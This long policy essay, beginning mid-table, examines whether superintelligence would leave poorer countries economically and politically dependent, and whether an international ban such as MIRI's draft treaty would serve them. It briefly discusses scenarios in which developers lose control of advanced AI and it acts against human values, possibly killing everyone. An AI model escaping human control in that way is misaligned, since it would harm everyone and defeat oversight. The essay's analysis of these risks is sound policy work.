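| AI adds half a point to growth | 2.5% | 1.05 |
| Machines take half of the tasks people still do | 7.7% | 1.8 |
| Machines take three-quarters of them | 12.1% | 2.7 |
| Machines take all of them | 18% | 4.95 |

The top row is close to the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), where AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The 18% comes from an earlier simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which people end up investing 56% of what they produce. Latham-Proença calls the main result too fragile to bet on literally. The direction of the result is better supported than the number. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Korinek, concludes that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines.

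### Where the ten years come from

Coefficient Giving gives several reasons why poorer countries would automate later. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and office work makes up more of the American economy than of Mali's. Robots are expensive, and poorer countries pay higher interest on loans to buy them. A robot is also less useful where the power often fails and nobody can repair it.

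Low wages delay automation too, as they may in the garment industry. In Malawi, this delay protects workers' jobs for a while but also keeps the country out of the fastest growth in history.

In the model, the lag is

D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the number of years it takes the cost of machines to halve, and R is how much less favourable the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer country. If R is 10 and costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years. If costs halve every year, it is only about 3.3 years. Superintelligence would presumably make machines cheaper very quickly, so ten years may be too long. But it might also make the leading countries grow faster, and the income gap depends on growth multiplied by the lag. A lag one-third as long would produce the same gap if AI added three times as much to growth.

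Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries over about two centuries. The slowest countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after the fastest, and mobile phones about eight years after. New technologies now arrive much sooner than they used to, but the gap in how heavily countries use them has grown. On average, non-Western countries use a technology only 47% as intensively as Western ones. Latham-Proença therefore adds a few years to that six-to-eight-year lag.

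Those technologies had ordinary payoffs, as Latham-Proença acknowledges. If AI could make a factory five times as productive, its owners would have far more reason to adopt it quickly than they had with telephones. This would help where firms had simply been slow to act, but much less where they lacked electricity or dollars, or where richer countries were outbidding them for a limited supply of robots.

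AI itself might also remove some obstacles. A chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough chemical engineers could ask a model for advice. Poorer countries can sometimes skip a stage of development. The economist Alex Imas pointed out in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany. But an automated factory requires far more than the cheap phone and signal that Nigerians needed for mobile banking.

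Rasmus Andersen, a researcher who commented on a draft of the post, raised the more worrying possibility that many poor countries never completed the earlier curves. Electricity, for example, is still unreliable or missing across much of the world. Latham-Proença concedes that the model is probably too optimistic on this point.

A country that stalls partway through automation is in a much worse position than one that follows the leaders with a fixed lag, because only stalling can make the gap keep doubling. If the leading countries automated everything and grew at 18%, while poorer countries stopped at three-quarters of the remaining tasks and grew at 12.1%, the gap between them would double about every 12 years for as long as those rates lasted.

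### Whether the gap would close afterwards

The model includes nothing that would close the gap, so it can't show that the gap would be permanent. Coefficient Giving describes four possible futures after the takeoff. Growth might stay high everywhere and leave the gap at about fivefold. The AI boost might be temporary, and poorer countries would then catch up because their boost would continue after the leaders had slowed down. Growth might keep accelerating and widen the gap further. Or poorer countries might grow faster than the leaders even while growth stayed high.

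The gap closes in two of these futures, but nobody has good estimates of how likely each one is. The last future is the most attractive, but Coefficient Giving argues that it would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free. If growth came mainly from robots and power stations, poorer countries would have to buy or build them.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, gives a more basic reason to doubt that poorer countries would catch up. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had plenty of workers who produced little, and could make them much more productive by importing existing machines and methods. If machines could do all the work, these workers would no longer be an advantage. A country's relative income would then depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start.

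Around 1960, South Korea was about as poor as Ghana. It used low wages to win export orders for clothes and wigs, invested the earnings in shipyards and steelworks, and later moved into electronics. It now makes memory chips that AI developers badly need, so it has gained leverage as well as income. Andersen's objection applies here too, because automation might take over the low-wage work that a country like Ethiopia would have to start with.

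Leicht points out that South Korea and Taiwan could shelter their industries for a while and then return to world markets because they were growing faster than everyone else. A country growing at 8% a year closes a fivefold gap with leaders growing at 2% in about 28 years. If the leaders grow at 18%, it has to grow at about 25% to catch up in the same time. No large economy has ever come close to 25%, although none has sustained 18% either.

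Natural resources would give some countries another way out of dependence. Trammell doubts that they would help most of these countries much, because resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's. Resources' share of income could rise a great deal if they proved hard to replace, but Trammell expects it to stay low for a long time, until machines have filled so much of the world that land and materials run short.

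Poorer countries could also buy shares in the economies that are pulling ahead. In the interview with Patel, Trammell recommended that developing countries start soon, either through state investment funds or by helping citizens buy shares. If returns averaged 15% a year, $1,000 invested for each citizen would grow to about $33,000 after 25 years. That is more than the average income the late adopters reach in Latham-Proença's scenario.

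The difficulties are finding the $1,000 and picking the right companies. Patel doubted that Nigeria owned much of Anthropic or the chipmaker SK Hynix, and worried that ordinary stock market funds would miss the private companies making the most money. Trammell replied that private companies account for well under 20% of the value of larger American firms, and that the leading AI companies would probably go public soon. Shares also wouldn't give a poorer state much leverage, because the controlling power could freeze them, as the United States did with about $7 billion of Afghanistan's central bank reserves in 2021.

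### How one country might outgrow all the others

The adoption-lag model assumes that growth levels off at 18%. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if growth kept speeding up. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can use its output to build more of them, which then produce the output to build still more. Bigger economies might then grow faster than smaller ones.

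Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output, everyone else has 40%, and k is 0.0005. The leader at first grows at 3% a year and the others at 2%:

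| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The other countries almost triple their output and still end up with 2% of the total. The equation gives the leader infinite output a few months after year 33, which is impossible, so physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration. Davidson's argument only needs the acceleration to last long enough for one country to pull far ahead.

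The most obvious objection to permanent dependence is that other countries could trade with one another. The United States has about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow on its own, the countries with the other 75% could act as a single larger economy and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow all the others combined.

One country could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from about a quarter to about 70%. The estimate assumes that American output grows eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a ratio of 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. If that group outgrew the rest of the world, most poorer states would be outside it and could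 trade only with the other countries it had excluded.

No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to replace ASML's lithography machines if it stopped trading with the Netherlands. Davidson doesn't think this would protect the other countries. A break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third in the short run, but an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly. The leading country could also separate gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that kept it ahead.

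Davidson finds the spread of technology a much better objection. Copying a technology is often easier than inventing it. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power to think with, and this alone helped others build similar systems. Similarly, a buyer can take a robot apart to see how it works. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services to factories in places like Germany. The new robots would then be in Germany, where the government could tax them.

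Davidson concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The American government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer at first and offend many of them. He thinks such an effort is most likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies set out to leave authoritarian countries behind.

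Copying also helps some poorer states more than others. Vietnam and Mexico have factories that could use superhuman advice, and Mexico can tax what its factories produce. Malawi has few factories, so companies would have less reason to take the technology there even if nobody stopped them.

A country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Without new resources, a leader would eventually run out of things to invent, and the others would catch up. But if the leader had 90% of world output when it reached space and claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, its share would no longer depend on staying ahead in technology. It might get even more if it arrived first and could keep everyone else out.

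The space argument is the most speculative one, but it also comes closest to showing that the dependence would be permanent, because it explains why a lead would outlast the technology that created it. It holds only if other countries would let one power take almost everything. Russia and China have nuclear weapons and strong reasons to object, although a country with superintelligence might find a defence against those weapons. Almost all poorer states would have to rely on other countries to object.

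### Richer countries with less influence

Leicht's claim depends on much less extreme growth. He expects countries on the permanent periphery to keep getting healthier and richer, at roughly the pace people have been used to since the Industrial Revolution, but to matter less and less. If a country's exports grew at 3% a year while the world economy grew at 18%, its share of the world economy would halve about every five years. Japanese machines or Italian suits would still sell, but buyers would hardly notice if the supply stopped.

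These countries would also do badly with old technology in fields such as cyber defence and financial trading, where their opponents would have newer AI. Leicht compares countries that fall behind to an eighteenth-century society that kept improving its sailing ships until it met steel-hulled steamships.

His argument is mostly about middle powers such as Germany. He fears that they will protect their own AI companies with "buy domestic" rules, and then have to protect every other industry that is stuck with worse AI. Low- and middle-income countries are less likely to make this mistake because they have less to protect, but they could end up stuck with worse AI anyway.

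Leicht's claim that the dependence would be permanent is the weakest part of his case. He writes that no economic position lasts, and that even the owners of gold, oil and spices did not dominate for long. He means this as a warning to countries that rely on one valuable export, but it should also apply to the leading AI countries, unless superintelligence lets them protect their lead in ways that earlier leaders could not.

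### Stopping others from building their own

The countries that control superintelligence could try to deny others the means to build it. Several tools for this already exist, including export controls on chips, restrictions on foreign access to models and measures against distillation. A government with superintelligence could also sabotage foreign developers, for example by breaking into their computers and corrupting their training runs. It might sincerely believe that it was keeping a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands.

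Past attempts to keep technology from other countries had mixed results. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting their best machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States anyway and soon built spinning machines in Rhode Island. Britain lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843, partly because its own machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

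Governments have been better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have them. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. The basic design is fairly well known, but a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and hard to hide. Most countries have also promised not to build one.

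If the main obstacle to building superintelligence is knowing how, it could spread as textile machinery did, but if the obstacle is getting enough chips, it could be restricted as nuclear weapons have been. Chips are currently even easier to control than uranium because their supply depends on TSMC and ASML. But developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. If superintelligence eventually required only as many as a large university owns, keeping other states from building it would require inspectors almost everywhere.

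Leaks of knowledge may also become rarer. Any of the thousands of human researchers at a large laboratory might change jobs, talk to a friend or sell secrets, but a laboratory that used only AI for research would have almost no such people. Human engineers who took the leader's products apart might be unable to understand them, or might take two years to copy something that was out of date in two months. If the copiers had AI nearly as good as the leader's, though, they would work faster too. How quickly technology spreads after superintelligence therefore depends largely on whether the second-best AI is months or years behind.

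A policy of denial would harm most poorer states indirectly. The United States would try to stop China, and perhaps France or India, from building superintelligence. It wouldn't need to stop Malawi, which couldn't build it anyway. But if the United States succeeded, Malawi would lose its best chance of a second seller.

Two leading states would also find it difficult to keep denying others access. If the United States and China both had superintelligence, each could gain customers and allies by offering Indonesia what the other withheld. They might agree not to, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to spread nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union had already given China a great deal of help with its nuclear programme in the 1950s, before the two fell out. Competition between companies in one country would have a similar effect if their government let them sell abroad.

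### How countries have regained leverage

Japan shows that a country can recover from a very weak position. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, Western powers made it sign treaties that limited the tariffs it could charge. Japan hired foreign engineers, sent students abroad and bought modern warships, mostly from Britain. It defeated Russia in 1905 and regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. It could do so partly because British shipyards were willing to sell it battleships and Britain wanted an ally against Russia.

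Dominance has also ended because the dominant power changed. Britain left India in 1947 after a long independence movement and a war that had put Britain deeply in debt. The Soviet Union lost control of Eastern Europe in 1989 largely because its leaders were no longer willing to use force to keep it. Neither India nor the Eastern European countries first had to become as rich or as well armed as the power that dominated them.

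Superintelligence could weaken the forces behind these reversals. A dominant power with robot soldiers and very fast growth might remain willing to pay for control, and its army couldn't change sides. Coefficient Giving cites Holden Karnofsky, one of its former heads, who wrote in 2021 that AI could help whoever held power keep it indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. His reasoning applies to rulers and ideologies within a country as well as to relations between countries. Machines could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death, whereas past empires depended on successors who often wanted something different.

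That is a reason to take permanent dependence seriously, but not to expect it. Permanent dependence would require one power, or several acting together, to get far ahead and never stop wanting to keep everyone else down. Latham-Proença's model does not cover this. A few years' delay and an indifferent leading power would be enough to cause a long but temporary loss of bargaining power.

Even temporary dependence could last a very long time. Japan took about fifty years to regain control of its tariffs. China, which accepted limits on its tariffs after losing the First Opium War in 1842, didn't fully regain control of them until around 1930. Faster technological progress might shorten the dependence of a country that still had access to the technology. But if a country lacked access, the leading states could make a century's worth of decisions in ten years, including how to divide up space,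 before anyone had to ask for its consent.

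## Whether a ban would serve poorer states better

Poorer states might be better off without superintelligence if it would leave them with little to bargain with for decades. Under an enforced international ban on developing it, the Philippines would keep more of its call centres, and rival powers would still want Zambia's support. The ban could be temporary and could leave today's AI in use.

The argument for a ban on these grounds has four premises:

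1. Without a ban, a few states and their firms would control superintelligence.
2. Poorer states would then lose their bargaining power for good.
3. That loss would outweigh whatever they gained from the technology.
4. A ban would prevent the loss and cost them less.

The bluntest form of the argument is that the United States and China may be gaining the power to limit every other country's progress. The nuclear powers kept most countries from getting nuclear weapons. The owners of superintelligence could similarly keep others from getting the means to invent things, by force if necessary, so the rest of humanity might never advance further than the owners allowed.

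A few nations could plausibly control superintelligence, given who owns the chips. Leicht similarly assumes that American developers would take most of the economic gains. Poorer states would probably lose the bargaining power they get from office work, but it is less certain that they would lose what they get from minerals, and nobody has shown that the loss would be permanent. The argument would still hold if the loss were temporary, since fifty years without leverage would also be bad, but a shorter loss justifies a smaller sacrifice.

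Showing that the loss would outweigh the gains is much harder. A government wants leverage mainly so that its people can live better, and a mother in Nigeria whose child was cured of sickle-cell disease might not care that her government had lost influence in Washington. In the earlier bargaining example, the poorer state ended up richer but weaker. Whether that is a bad deal depends on how the stronger state behaves afterwards.

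### If nobody can steer the system

The argument so far assumes that the owners of superintelligence can control it. If they can't, bargaining power stops mattering, and the reason for a ban is to avoid a catastrophe that would harm both Ghanaians and Americans.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* warns that developers have no foolproof way of making the most advanced models act in line with human values, and that a failure could kill a great many people, possibly everyone. It urges anyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever influence they have to shape how the technology develops.

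The likelihood of such a catastrophe is still a matter of opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt development, and their draft treaty is the most detailed proposal for a ban.

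Dependence requires machines that obey their owners, so it can't happen in the same future as loss of control. A government that doesn't know which future it faces can still count both as reasons for a ban, but the two risks call for different bans. A ban meant only to prevent loss of control would be lifted once researchers had made superintelligence safe, which is when dependence should be most worrying, because the owners could then use the system with confidence.

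Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving safety problems and agree that their methods work, and once there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the technology. They leave world leaders to decide whether to require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power as well. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal of October 2025, would lift its prohibition once there was a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Neither proposal mentions sharing the benefits. A poorer state could therefore support a ban for thirty years and see it lifted just when that state had the most reason to want it.

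### The argument for middle powers

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* gives a fuller version of the argument, written mainly for middle powers. In its scenario where countries make no agreement to stop, AI comes to do most AI research, so the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest and its lead keeps growing. The race then ends with one power dominating all the others, people losing control of AI, or a country that is falling behind starting a war while it still can.

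A middle power has little chance of winning this race or of stopping it alone. It can ally with a superpower and hope that its ally wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the ally has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. It then has to treat its partner well, and the partner would have no recourse if it didn't. If, to use invented odds, the ally has a 50% chance of winning, a 90% chance of keeping control, a 90% chance of avoiding war and a 50% chance of treating its partner well afterwards, the strategy would succeed about 20% of the time.

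A proposed treaty builds on this analysis. Middle powers would form a coalition, cut off trade in AI goods and services with countries outside it, and punish dangerous development with penalties that rise from sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The treaty is meant to make each superpower eventually prefer joining to facing the others alone. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its people.

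The population requirement would give poorer states leverage over the coalition. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia have well over a fifth of world output but about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, which has about 18%, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Nigeria. Rich members would presumably have to offer something in return for their signatures.

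The rest of the reasoning applies less well to poorer states. Japan has a lot of independence to lose, whereas Panama couldn't resist the American invasion in 1989 and couldn't resist one now. Panama also has more to gain from faster growth. Most poorer states also have little to wager with. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued American partner and "not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and location to win large concessions. Malawi would get very little for pledging its loyalty to Washington.

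The United States could also break up the coalition as it could a buyers' group, by offering one member early access, or it could threaten members with tariffs. In 2017, 122 governments, mostly of poorer countries, adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The proposed AI coalition would have trade penalties, which that treaty lacks, but a superpower that believed it was two years from superintelligence might accept almost any economic loss to reach it.

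### What poorer countries would give up

Poorer countries could lose a great deal of growth under a ban. In Latham-Proença's scenario, those that automate ten years late still reach an average income of about $22,000 after 25 years. If their present average of $4,200 grew at 4% a year under a ban, which would be a good record, it would reach about $11,000. Their citizens could therefore be twice as rich without a ban, though dependent on the nations that control superintelligence, provided that the takeoff happened and reached them at all.

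Medicine is the strongest argument for going ahead. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

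(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom argues that people who are poor, sick or old should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Poorer countries have younger populations, whose members have more time to wait, but he says this only narrows the gap in remaining years of life between poor and rich countries. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is therefore earlier.

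This reasoning assumes that poor people would get the medicine. Bostrom leaves aside how the benefits would be split between countries, but his formula is easy to extend. Let a be the chance that someone in Malawi ever gets the treatments, and suppose she otherwise has her usual 40 years. The launch helps her when

(1 − x) × (a × 1,400 + (1 − a) × 40) > 40

The limit on x falls from 97% to 77% if a is 10%, and to 25% if a is 1%. A ten-year delay in getting the treatments would lower the limit only to about 96%, even though more than a fifth of people would die during the delay. On these assumptions, a poor person should prefer a ban only if exclusion is nearly complete.

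Few people would accept such odds, for good reasons. The formula adds up years of life, so by that measure the deaths of 97 people out of 100 are worthwhile if the other three live for 1,400 years. It also leaves out everyone not yet born, who would never live if humanity died out. Bostrom allows for some of this in later versions of the model, where each extra year of life is worth a little less than the last. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom places Bostrom among those arguing for faster AI development, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

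Bostrom's own results support some delay when the danger is high. In his basic model, waiting is worthwhile until another year of safety work would save only about as many lives as ordinary deaths would take. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fifth each year, that point comes when the risk has fallen to about 10%. A risk that starts at 50% would justify waiting about seven years, and one that starts at 20% about three. He favours moving quickly to the point where AI could do nearly all human work, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely. The halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind could last decades.

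Whether a ban would save lives overall depends heavily on its length. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year ban. A 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million deaths on average. Even if superintelligence could have prevented every ordinary death from the first day, a ten-year ban that removed the whole danger would therefore prevent more deaths than it allowed, but a twenty-year ban would not. This rough count overstates the benefit of superintelligence, which would need time to develop and deliver its cures. It also treats the death of an old man as equal to that of a baby, although extinction would take many more years of life from the baby.

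### What existing AI could still provide

A ban on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily stop poorer countries from using AI. The World Bank says they don't need large models or big data centres to benefit. Small, cheap tools can help a nurse diagnose a patient, a farmer choose when to plant or a tax office find unpaid bills. The Bank estimates that AI could make people meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to its estimate of 18.7% for rich ones.

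Many of the remaining obstacles don't depend on how capable the models are. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. A government could work on both during a ban. The Bank says AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but it is mostly describing the spread of tools like these, so supporters of superintelligence can't argue that a ban would prevent that progress.

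The separation isn't perfect, because developers often make small models by training them on the output of large ones. Without better large models, the small ones would improve more slowly. A ban that also stopped the publication of open-weight models would leave poorer states more dependent on the remaining suppliers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists restrictions on open source among the measures that countries might use to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

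### What MIRI's draft would allow

Scher and colleagues base their limits on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
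| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below what some developers already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The limits could also fall if developers learned to do more with less computation.

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Adapting an existing model with 8 billion parameters to Zulu, using 10 billion tokens, would take about 5 × 10^20 operations. That is a twentieth of the lower limit, so South Africa wouldn't need permission. Building a similar model from scratch, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, so South Africa would need written permission from both US and Chinese inspectors.

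The draft also restricts where countries keep their chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower training limit and four years to reach the upper one. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university laboratory might have. A large university in Nairobi might therefore have to move its machines to a facility that inspectors could visit.

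Existing models could stay in use, so a hospital in Dhaka could keep using the one it had. The draft permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and lets its technical body approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. A developer might get permission to train a better model for reading X-rays.

The ban would cover research as well as training, because better methods would otherwise soon make the limits on training useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 15 in eight years.

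If someone tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. MIRI says anyone using force would have to explain why, limit the harm to others and stop once the dangerous work had stopped. These measures could also apply to countries that never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to help ensure it couldn't build superintelligence afterwards.

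### A ban with its own hierarchy

The United States and China would run the system as the first members of an Executive Council, which would appoint the head of the technical body, set its budget and have to agree unanimously on any change to the treaty. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The Council could invite other governments to join its discussions, and it might later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI, a standard Fiji and Malawi are unlikely to meet.

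Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects existing power and that fewer decision-makers can act faster. They have a point, because a ban that the United States or China rejected would fail. Poorer states would also benefit because only Council members would pay for the regular budget. But the United States and China, the two governments that poorer states fear depending on, would decide which AI was safe, which countries had cheated and when the ban should end.

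MIRI modelled the draft's opening article on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967. All other members had to promise never to get one. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament that the five have not kept.

MIRI's draft would be fairer in one important way. The United States and China would give up superintelligence along with everyone else, so the ban wouldn't create a permanent class of owners. But it could preserve their lead in ordinary AI. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, over ten times the proposed limit. The owners of these models could keep using them, while a latecomer such as India couldn't legally train a rival on the same scale. A country's options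 would depend on what it had done before a certain date, as with the 1967 cut-off for nuclear tests.

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main suppliers of nuclear technology then formed a group to tighten export controls. In 2008, at American urging, that group exempted India, which could then buy reactors and fuel abroad while keeping its bombs. Most countries couldn't have refused to sign for 40 years and then won such an exemption. India might win a similar exemption from an AI ban, but a smaller state that followed its example would probably just face sanctions.

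An unequal treaty can be good for its weaker members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, and poorer countries would have suffered too if dozens of their neighbours had built bombs. Almost every government has joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The treaty's members evidently think unequal rules are better than none, though some joined under pressure.

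States without nuclear weapons had their best chance to improve the terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, when its initial 25-year term ended and members had to decide whether to extend it for a limited time or forever. They agreed to make it permanent in exchange for several promises, including one to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests. Governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996, but it still hasn't taken effect, and the states without nuclear weapons no longer have an expiry date to bargain with.

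MIRI's draft provides for a review every three years but sets no date on which the other members could let the ban lapse. A fixed term, renewable by a vote of all members, would give poorer states regular leverage. It would also give every country a reason to prepare for a failed vote, perhaps by storing chips, so people who fear extinction would probably oppose it.

### Whether enforcement needs poorer states

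China and India were paid to join the Montreal Protocol because the ozone layer couldn't recover without them. Most poorer states would have a much weaker claim to payment for joining an AI ban. The ban would rely on controlling chips, nearly all of which come from firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A country without large numbers of chips couldn't easily break the rules. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling the chips, the factories and access to cloud computing could work without every country's signature.

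Some countries would matter more to a ban than others. Malaysia has large data centres in Johor, and India has many engineers who could do forbidden research. A laboratory could also move to a poor country to escape the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, so a country that attracted a few hundred of them could be a serious problem for the ban. More countries would matter if better methods made a dangerous training run possible with only a few chips.

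Threatening to host such a laboratory would be very risky. When Indonesia withheld flu samples, other countries negotiated with it. But MIRI treats North Korea and Iran, which faced sanctions and sabotage, as examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, although Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A poor state that tried to bargain by threatening to break an AI ban might also be sanctioned, sabotaged or bombed.

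The cost of monitoring gives poorer states a safer kind of leverage. MIRI acknowledges that smaller countries may hesitate to join because monitoring would cost them more relative to their economies. It recommends that rich members share the cost, provide technical help and let others use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful purposes. Access to those clusters could be worth a lot to African countries, which have very few chips. But MIRI presents it as an incentive to join, alongside import bans and chip restrictions for countries that stay out. A poorer state could probably get more by asking for a guaranteed amount of computing power before signing.

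A ban could help poorer states only if the two leading powers trusted each other enough to stop developing superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies two problems: verifying a ban and getting states to accept the monitoring it would require. It compares some proposals for international control to the 1946 American plans for nuclear energy. The Soviet Union rejected those plans, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

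In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that inspectors can't examine an AI model the way they examine a reactor, because data, methods and skilled people are spread across the world economy. He thinks middle powers should instead help write limits that each country would want to keep whatever its rivals did, such as requiring a person to authorise lethal force. Such limits could make a war less likely but would not stop one country from owning superintelligence.

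Amir is right about software, but MIRI's inspectors would mainly look for large collections of expensive chips, which are much easier to find. They would have more trouble detecting secret research or any method that needed few chips. As for trust, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He expects people to become more convinced of the danger as they see what AI systems just short of superintelligence can do. That would help a ban, but the ban might come very late.

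A badly designed ban could leave poorer states worse off than no ban. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. The controlling powers would then have advanced weapons while a clinic in Bangladesh couldn't buy civilian AI products. He also warns that chips and methods might keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance explosively when the pause ended. The countries with the most chips, mainly those that lead now, would benefit first.

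### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. All the values are invented. Suppose a poorer state scores a catastrophe at 0, a future in which it shares fully in the benefits of superintelligence at 100, and a ban at 50. If countries go ahead, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they avoid catastrophe, there is a 30% chance that the owners share the benefits and a 70% chance that the state ends up dependent. With D for the value of dependence, the expected score for building superintelligence is

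0.9 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × D)

If D is 40, building scores 52, which is higher than the ban's score. If D is 30, building scores 46, which is lower. Dependence is worse than a ban at either value, so two people could agree on that and on every probability but still disagree about whether to build.

| Value of dependence | Score for building | Ban wins if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|
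| 20 | 40 | 0% |
| 30 | 46 | 2% |
| 40 | 52 | 14% |
| 60 | 65 | 31% |

The last column shows how much of the argument for a ban rests on fear of catastrophe. Someone who values dependence at 20 would want a ban even if superintelligence were perfectly safe, because of the lost bargaining power alone. At 30, a small risk of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban. At 60, dependence is better than a ban, so only the danger of catastrophe could justify one.

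The value someone puts on dependence rests partly on a prediction about how the nations that control superintelligence would behave. It should be high if they would sell the country cheap medicine and otherwise leave it alone, and low if they would take its minerals or forget about it. The value also reflects how much that person thinks independence is worth. A woman with untreated cancer might put dependence at 80 because it could save her life, while her foreign minister puts it at 30, and more research on AI wouldn't settle their disagreement.

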